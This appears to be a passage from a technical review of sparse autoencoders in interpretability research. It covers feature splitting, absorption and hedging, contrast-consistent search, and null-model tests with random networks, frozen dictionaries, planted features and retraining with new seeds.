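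Real SAEs seem to fall between these extremes. Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Capture worked best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the shapes broke into pieces, and with more, redundant latents became active. They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each known shape. They found dilution, since the fit kept improving until they had added many more latents than the shape has dimensions.

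Individual latents still covered limited stretches. On the curve for years, some followed the last digit and were active every ten years, while others followed the decade. On the circle for days of the week, latents specialised in particular days. The data may be partly responsible for this, since English has only seven names for days. But the regions where the latents were active also had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts, with wedges for TopK and straight cuts for SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty. Those differences must come from the discovery method, because the network and the prompts were the same.

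An SAE that reconstructs its inputs well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its code, even if no single latent shows it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for continuous properties in groups of latents, using a model from physics that gives each pair a coupling J. After accounting for the activity of all other latents, J is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured shapes should produce positive couplings, and tiled shapes should produce negative ones.

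Without using labels, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions did not recover the known groups clearly. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the groups. Negative couplings also don't show whether a property is continuous, since latents for separate categories, such as species of fish, would exclude each other too. To test for continuity, we have to check whether activations fill the space between the latents' regions.

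### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even when features are single directions, as an SAE's designers assume, the SAE can distort them if they are correlated. The correlation can be as simple as one feature implying another.

Feature splitting replaces a general latent in a small dictionary with several specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model had one latent for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for tokens beginning with a lowercase l, both aligned with the direction for "begins with L".

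The correlation here is that every word beginning with L starts with either a capital or a lowercase letter. Suppose the network represents "begins with L", "capital" and "lowercase" as perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a strength of 1 when present. Three latents, one for each direction, can rebuild all these activations with a sparsity penalty proportional to 2. As with dogs and spaniels, combining directions lowers the penalty, in this case to about 1.41 with two latents that each point halfway between "begins with L" and one of the cases. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the two specific latents even when there is room for a general one. If there is room for only one latent, and the two cases are equally common, the best direction contains twice as much of "begins with L" as of either case. This leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained, so splitting the latent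 once a second is available reduces the reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and some tasks need the finer distinction. They are more concerned about absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another and the latent for the general feature fails to activate on some examples it should cover. For instance, a "dog" latent may be inactive on spaniels.

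To show that the sparsity term rewards this, they defined a quantity δ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the expected sparsity penalty is proportional to

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In their toy data, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20. Complete absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. This formula lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs the general feature. If every direction must have a length of 1, the penalty still falls, but only to 0.27.

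The specific feature need not always imply the general one. In another toy experiment, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, and the general latent's activity still fell from 1.00 when its feature occurred alone to 0.67 when both were present.

In one SAE for Gemma, a latent for tokens beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "begins with S" component from the latent's direction, so that component must have carried the first-letter information. Anyone who labelled the first latent from its strongest examples would not have noticed that it was inactive on "short".

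Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers published. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it counts a case only when the general latent is completely inactive and one absorbing latent has a much larger effect than all the others. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the exact rates depend partly on that choice.

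Feature hedging occurs when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) traced it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent. A general feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature in another 10%. We can again call these features "dog" and "spaniel" and give them perpendicular directions of length 1.

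A latent that points exactly along "dog" misses the whole spaniel component in 10% of inputs, so its expected squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards "spaniel" lowers the error to 0.07. The tilted latent wrongly adds 0.28 of "spaniel" to every ordinary dog, but its error on spaniels is smaller. Squared error penalises one large error more heavily than several small ones, so training produces the mixture rather than the correct direction.

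A correlation between two features is enough to cause hedging, even if neither feature implies the other. When the correlation was negative, the latent for one feature included a negative amount of the other. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, although the SAE's fixed offset absorbed the average amount of the missing feature. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the distortion when the correlation was weak and positive, because the distorted latent was active more often than the correct one. It did not help when one feature implied the other or when the correlation was negative.

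Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent's direction should move along the new one's. They measured this movement, subtracted the amount expected for random directions, and compared the result with an SAE that had trained equally long without added latents. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. The movement was much larger in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it did not reach zero in any of them.

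The effects of dictionary size and sparsity on the three distortions are as follows:

| Distortion | Larger dictionary | Fewer active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | More | More |
| Absorption | More | More |
| Hedging | Less | Slightly more in some designs |

Changing the dictionary size therefore reduces one distortion but increases another, and changing the sparsity involves a similar tradeoff. In the experiments on first letters, very sparse SAEs had latents with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones had the reverse. No SAE did as well as a linear classifier trained with labels.

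The correlations also matter when an SAE is applied to new data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data in which some pairs of features never occurred together, then tested them on those pairs. The SAEs recovered the features less well. One possible cause is the single-step encoder, which O'Neill and Klindt proved falls short even with a good dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best code for each activation, but this did not close the gap while they kept the SAE's dictionary. With the true dictionary, the same search recovered the features almost perfectly.

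Most of the error therefore came from the directions the SAE learned. This fits with absorption and hedging, which both change the directions. An older dictionary learning method found better directions on small problems, but it also failed when there were many features.

### A consistency test that every feature passes

SAEs are not the only discovery methods with this weakness. *Contrast-consistent search*, a method for finding what a language model knows, relies on logical consistency instead of sparsity. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it. For each question, the user writes two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". One is true and the other false, so their probabilities of being true should add up to 1. The method trains a classifier p on the model's activations, without labels, to make the following quantity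 small on average:

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The second term rules out a classifier that outputs ½ for every input. The argument for the method is that few features other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features are consistent in this way. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city, a classifier can set p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the property, and p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1 when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is exactly 0. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such classifiers, and only one gives all the right answers.

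The proof concerns the objective and does not establish which classifier training will find. The method uses a linear classifier, so it can detect a property only if that property is linearly decodable from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with planted distractors. In one, they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each film review, and the classifier often detected which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. They conclude that existing unsupervised methods seem to find whichever feature of the activations is most prominent.

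The representation biases that Lampinen and colleagues found are therefore a concern here too. Contrast-consistent search can still find truth when truth is the most prominent feature that differs between the statements. But a low loss isn't evidence that it has found truth, because the distractor gives a low loss too. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

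### Choosing assumptions to fit the data

Since no unsupervised method can do without assumptions, it is not a decisive objection to SAEs that they make some. Hindupur and colleagues argue that researchers should choose an SAE whose assumptions match what they know about the data. To show how, they designed one called SpaDE for concepts that differ in dimension and that no flat boundary separates. It replaces the usual scores with distances to learned points, or prototypes:

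z = sparsemax(−λd), where dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Here λ is a scaling factor, and sparsemax is the projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 to three prototypes, the coefficients are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With squared distances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2, they are 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore varies between inputs, and a latent can be active in a limited region surrounding its prototype. One such latent could isolate "hot" in the temperature example.

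SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. Hindupur and colleagues also trained small language models on an artificial fragment of English, where SpaDE had perfect latents for parts of speech and the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders scored lower. On activations of DINOv2, an image network, SpaDE had the highest-scoring latents for all ten classes of picture, including perfect ones for four classes, among them French horns and gas pumps.

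These tests suit SpaDE well, because each word in the fragment has one part of speech and each picture belongs to one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only concepts that exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues proved that prototypes cannot separate properties that a network adds together, because each prototype represents one particular combination. To cover every combination of ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE would need 100 prototypes but could use just 20 directions. On Llama's activations, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five main designs that Bhalla and colleagues trained. SpaDE can also split a concept too finely, as it did with one of the artificial clusters.

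Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, build in the assumption that features form hierarchies. They arrange the latents in nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "begins with S" but none for "short", the general latent has to be active on "short" too, which works against absorption. But the smallest dictionary has few latents, so hedging gets worse. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues improved these SAEs by changing how much each dictionary counts in the training objective, though both distortions remained.

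Text also has an order, which two designs from 2025 and 2026 use to look for features that persist over time. As with the recordings of mixed sources, order provides information that shuffled activations lack. Barin-Pacela and colleagues keep the usual sparsity assumption but search for a separate code for each activation. With a learned dictionary, their method outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight classification tasks they tried with Gemma 2 2B.

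Choosing an SAE's assumptions is easiest to justify when researchers know about the structure independently of the SAE. For example, they already know that text has an order, that spaniels are dogs and that the days of the week repeat. They rarely know how a network arranges a concept that nobody has thought of, and finding such concepts was one reason to work without labels. A design that works for the days of the week may therefore be a poor choice for the rest of the dictionary.

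## Tests with random networks, random dictionaries and planted features

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well it reconstructs activations and how well a language model can describe its latents. High scores are evidence that the SAE has found a network's features only if scores are clearly lower when no such features exist. Several groups have checked this with null models, comparison systems that lack the structure under test. Others have planted features to compare an SAE's results with a known answer.

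### Saliency maps from random networks

These tests follow earlier work on image networks. A saliency map marks the pixels that seem to matter for a network's answer, and people had often judged such maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two stricter tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised the labels of more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

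The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a class changes when a pixel changes. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Gradient maps passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

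Some methods make a map by multiplying the gradient by each pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the outline of the digit is always visible. Randomizing the top layers reduced the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps to about zero, but the maps still looked alike because the outline comes from the picture.

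The result of such a test also depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, the maps of the trained and random networks can both mark that object, either because the method ignores the weights or because there is little else to mark. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A good map of the trained network should mark only that object, while a map of a random network should not favor it. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test.

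### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the first of these tests to SAEs. (Their paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model begins by looking up a vector for every token, called its embedding, which the later layers then process. The researchers trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

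| Version | Weights of the layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Random layers | Random | Learned |
| Random layers and embeddings | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Before training | Random starting values | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Control | Learned | Random, and new each time the token occurs |

In the second and third versions, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. This matters because the overall size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. By most measures, these two versions were closer to the trained model than the other random version, the model before training, was.

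The auto-interpretability scores came from a task that takes less compute than predicting how active a latent is. After describing a latent, a language model read passages with certain tokens marked. The latent was active on the marked tokens in some passages but not in others, and the language model had to tell which were which using only the description. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen latents for each SAE.

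In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and their gap from the trained version narrowed as the models grew.

The control keeps the trained weights but is the only version in which a token has no fixed vector. It scores near chance, whereas the versions with random weights and fixed vectors score about as well as the trained model. High scores therefore seem to depend on whether the activations identify each token, and much less on what the layers have learned. However, the control can't show that learned weights contribute nothing. Its input contains no information about the text, so even a perfectly trained network could not produce a latent that follows the text. The control does show that the scoring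 procedure does not give high scores to fluent descriptions of meaningless latents.

It is not surprising that token identity survives random layers. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the active features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the same features are active on the same tokens. This argument is only approximate for the nonlinear steps in a transformer. But each layer adds its output to a running total that began as the token's vector, which helps carry the token's identity forward.

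The latents of the random networks fit this explanation. In the version with random layers and embeddings, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Each latent responded to identical tokens in uses that a person would not put together.

### A measure that separates the two

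Heap and colleagues had expected the random networks to have only simple latents of this kind, so they also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. Let p(t) be the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t, counted over the passages where the latent is most active. The entropy of the latent is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

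In the trained models, the entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. But the control had the highest entropy because its latents responded to tokens indiscriminately, so high entropy is not enough to identify a learned feature. The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a good description, whereas in the random models latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions.

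An average score hides this difference. Suppose single-token latents average 0.90 and more abstract ones average 0.85. A random network with only single-token latents would average 0.90, and a trained network with a tenth of its latents abstract would average 0.895. The averages are almost the same even though a tenth of the trained network's latents have no counterpart in the random one. Heap and colleagues therefore say that their result does not imply that SAEs fail to find learned features. They recommend using random networks as a routine comparison, along with better measures of how abstract a latent is.

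Entropy over tokens is a rough measure of abstraction. A latent for banks as financial institutions may be active mainly on the token "bank" and so have low entropy, even though the network has to use context to distinguish this meaning from the bank of a river. A latent that is active on three unrelated tokens has higher entropy but is no more abstract.

Two earlier comparisons found clearer differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. This agrees with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model, although nobody has established why size matters. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights.

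Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess result differs because many ideas in language are rare, while useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be. Another explanation seems at least as likely. A knight's position depends on the game so far, so a latent that detects only the latest token cannot represent it, whereas a single word of text often reveals the topic. If this is right, random networks should also do badly in language on tests of properties that no single token reveals, such as irony.

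### Planting features in artificial data

Tests with random networks don't show which features an SAE should have found in the trained network. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data.

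The four types were TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

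When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a match with cosine similarity above 0.8. The best match in a random dictionary of this size would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.35.

In a second data set, the frequency of the features ranged from about 6% of activations to about 3 per million. All four types of SAE now accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

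An SAE can miss most of the features and still reconstruct much of the activity. The feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a few features account for most of the activity. The most common 7% produce half of it, and the most common 9% produce 59%. An SAE that represented only those 9% could therefore explain more than half of the variance while missing over 90% of the features. If the 43% that TopK recovered are the most common ones, they account for nearly 99% of the activity. Whether the SAE has done well depends on whether we care about typical activations or about rare features, such as one for an unusual kind of deception.

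The test is also difficult. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes roughly 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 100 dimensions, which is all the data have. However, TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the directions could be learned from those data. The other three must therefore have failed in that setting because of the discovery method.

It is harder to say which part of the method is at fault. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit on active latents gives TopK less room to find alternative solutions. But TopK assumes that every input has the same number of active features, and in these data the number varied, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK allows for that variation, so its assumption fitted the data better, yet it failed here and recovered less than TopK.

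The planted features were independent, unlike those of real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 2026 artificial dataset with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a planted feature and its best match was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. All four accounted for at least 84% of the variance. TopK's lead over the others therefore does not depend on the features being independent.

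### Freezing parts of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison there. They kept the trained model and limited what the SAE could learn. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
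- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random and never change. The SAE can learn only the thresholds at which latents become active and the dictionary.
- In the soft-frozen version, the encoder learns freely, and the dictionary directions can move as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The tests used two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 latents per SAE, and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. A language model described 200 latents from each SAE and then predicted whether each latent would be active on new passages, half of which activated it. For BatchTopK on the earlier Gemma layer, the predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen version. The frozen-encoder version did much worse, with predictions more than 70% accurate for only about 30% of its latents.

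The other scores for the same layer, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the one or five latents that best distinguish it. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, such as changing the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while its output for the language spoken there remains French.

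No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on everything. Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as the baselines matching fully trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Of the baselines, the frozen decoder is the best at probing and the worst at editing.

The differences are also more consistent than the word "match" suggests. The researchers made 30 comparisons for each measure, across the two models, the three layers and two types of SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for editing. Each SAE was run only three times, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

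Some of the editing scores are hard to interpret because an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The score averages two success rates, one for changing the chosen fact and one for leaving the others alone, and such an edit would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On the later Gemma layer, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which may mean only that none of the SAEs could edit much at that layer. On the earlier layer, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, much closer to 0.5 than to the fully trained SAE's 0.72.

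The probing results are a stronger challenge. A random dictionary with a learned encoder scored within 0.03 of full training, and even a random encoder scored 0.64. As with the face-selective units of untrained image networks, these scores may only reflect the number of random units. A concept spread across many dimensions of the activations slightly affects many random directions, and the probing test picks the best of about 74,000. A good probing score therefore doesn't show that training gave the concept its own latent.

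Even the random dictionary contains some information from the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew it from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so its directions are more likely to point where the activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly instead, variance explained fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

### How much a soft-frozen dictionary can learn

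The soft-frozen version has the most striking scores, but it is also the least restricted. If r is a latent's random starting direction, its direction d can become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The length is still 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely, so 36% of the squared length is open to learning.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. This is correct, but a latent does not need to get that close. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Training can raise the similarity to about 0.6 by choosing u to point along the feature.

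Several latents together can match a feature more closely than one can. If m latents learn the same feature and are equally active, their learned parts add up to 0.6m, while their random parts point in different directions and add up to only about 0.8√m. For 16 latents, the totals are 9.6 and 3.2, and the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the feature. These SAEs had about 160 latents active at a time, so latents could combine in this way, though nobody has shown that they do.

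The experimenters also tried stricter limits, and we can compare the results with those of a completely frozen dictionary that had the same kind of random start:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Length of the free part | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
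| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95. In the last row, however, removing the last 0.31 of freedom lowers the editing score by 0.12 and variance explained by 0.26, more than all the earlier restrictions combined. This suggests that both depend heavily on a small learned part. Probing hardly depends on the dictionary, because it uses only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. The auto-interpretability score also uses only this activity, so the 88% for the soft-frozen version comes from an encoder that was free to learn.

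The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 after observing ordinary training. In a JumpReLU SAE, variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most directions were still close to where they had started, and ended at 0.86. They infer that SAEs may improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions. If so, the soft-frozen version differs little from an ordinary SAE, so we would expect similar scores, and it is a poor null model. Even then, the high score with so little movement is a reason to doubt that each latent has found a feature.

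*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of independently trained dictionaries with the similarity expected of random ones. In runs with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random level. A plateau in reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the dictionary directions have settled.

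Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. That criticism also applies to one of their own conclusions. Frozen TopK SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on Gemma, and they infer that TopK's success with planted features does not carry over to real models. But if the scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the right features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

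### Languages with a known grammar

Planted directions are convenient for testing, but a real network has to compute its features from its input. Researchers can get closer to that situation by training a network on an artificial language whose rules they wrote. Menon and colleagues trained networks on matched brackets, arithmetic and a fragment of English, and compared the latents of their SAEs with the quantities that the grammars require.

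The arithmetic language puts operators before the numbers they apply to. A program can check such an expression by counting how many more complete expressions are needed. The count starts at 1. A digit lowers it by 1, an operator that takes two expressions raises it by 1, and one that takes three raises it by 2. The expression is finished when the count reaches 0. The network almost always produced valid expressions, so it must track something equivalent to this count, and one latent was active exactly when the count was at 1. For the bracket language, some latents were active only beyond a certain depth of nesting, and others matched each closing bracket with its opening one.

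The counter and the depth can't be read from any single token, so these latents can't be simple token detectors like "Stark". They are therefore better evidence of computation in the network, but training may not have produced them. Even random layers combine information from earlier tokens, and an average of opening and closing brackets is related to depth. An SAE trained on the same network with random weights would help to show whether the latents depend on the network's training.

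Menon and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the counter latent. They gave the network unfinished expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and fixed the latent at its largest value, zero and the negative of its largest value. The network completed every expression correctly at all three settings. The latent tracks the counter, but the network's output did not depend on the latent. The SAE read the activations between the network's two layers, so the second layer may use other signals there to work out the count.

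Menon and colleagues' modified training method, which rewards latents for affecting the output, produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs in the English fragment but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. The results differ because in this grammar the same kinds of word follow an adjective wherever it occurs, while what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, which the network needs attention to determine. Menon and colleagues argue that their method favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, which excludes those that work through attention. A researcher who didn't know the grammar might have concluded that the network has no feature for nouns.

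### Dictionaries without a network

We can also train a dictionary directly on the inputs, without a network. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding, an older form of dictionary learning, to natural images. The dictionary elements resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular positions and angles. So when an SAE finds edge detectors in an image network, the statistics of photographs and a preference for sparsity may be enough to explain them.

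Similar work on text is less developed. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings of Pythia models and on GloVe word embeddings, and compared the results with those for Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They measured how much variance an SAE could explain at a given sparsity. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than the noise, but the margin was smaller than for artificial data with planted features. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely.

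An experiment with planted features had a similar result. The original data were much easier to reconstruct sparsely than noise, but the difference was small after both had passed through a random network. A random network can therefore make data without sparse features look as if they had them. Heap and colleagues do not know how much of SAEs' success on random transformers comes from this effect and how much from sparse structure already in the text.

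These tests concern sparsity and do not show which latents would appear without a network. A learning algorithm produced the GloVe vectors from word counts, so they are not raw data. To find out whether a latent for, say, legal language needs a language model, we would have to train a dictionary on the word counts of short passages and look for a matching element.

Schuster's simulations of gene activity show why it helps to examine each stage separately. Schuster trained an autoencoder on the simulated measurements, then trained SAEs on the autoencoder's internal representation. Linear regression on that representation showed what the autoencoder had kept, which could then be compared with what the SAE found. In the larger simulation, regression could recover fairly well which gene programs were active in each type of cell, but no single SAE latent matched this information, so the SAE had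 failed to isolate something that was present. The random variables at the start of the simulated process were the hardest to recover, even by regression, so much of that loss came before the SAE. Larger autoencoders reconstructed the measurements better but tended to preserve less about these variables.

### What each comparison can rule out

The comparisons remove different things, so they support different conclusions:

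| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | A score does not require anything the network learned | Whether particular latents require learning |
| New random vector for each token occurrence | The scoring procedure does not reward every latent | Whether a high score reflects more than token identity |
| SAE with frozen parts | A score does not require the frozen part to learn | Whether the parts that still learn have found real features |
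| Dictionary trained on the inputs | A feature can arise without a network | Whether the network also represents and uses it |
| Planted features or known grammar | A method misses features that are present | Whether it does better or worse on a real network |

The first three comparisons mostly concern average scores, so a researcher defending a single latent has to apply them to that latent. If an SAE trained on a random network has a latent that is active on the same tokens, the original latent is not evidence of learning. If the SAE has no such latent, chance is a less likely explanation, although even two SAEs trained on the same network can differ.

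Showing that a feature requires training does not settle whether it reflects the data or the learner. Randomizing the weights removes the effects of both the data and the training procedure, so a feature that disappears could reflect a strong correlation in the text, a bias of the training procedure, or both. Of the tests described here, only Adebayo and colleagues' test with shuffled labels changes the data while keeping the architecture and the training procedure the same. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to train it on text with some of the correlations removed.

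## Repeating the search with other seeds, other models and other data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Researchers can train a second SAE on the same activations, changing only the seed. If its latents are different, the difference cannot come from the data or the network, because both stayed the same. Researchers also run similar comparisons in which they change only the size of the dictionary, only the network, or only the data.

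### Latents that return with a new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

The latents of an SAE have no meaningful order, so number 5 in one SAE may correspond to number 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the dictionary directions and once on the encoder's weights, which determine when each latent is active. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure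 was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with other seeds. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in a new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

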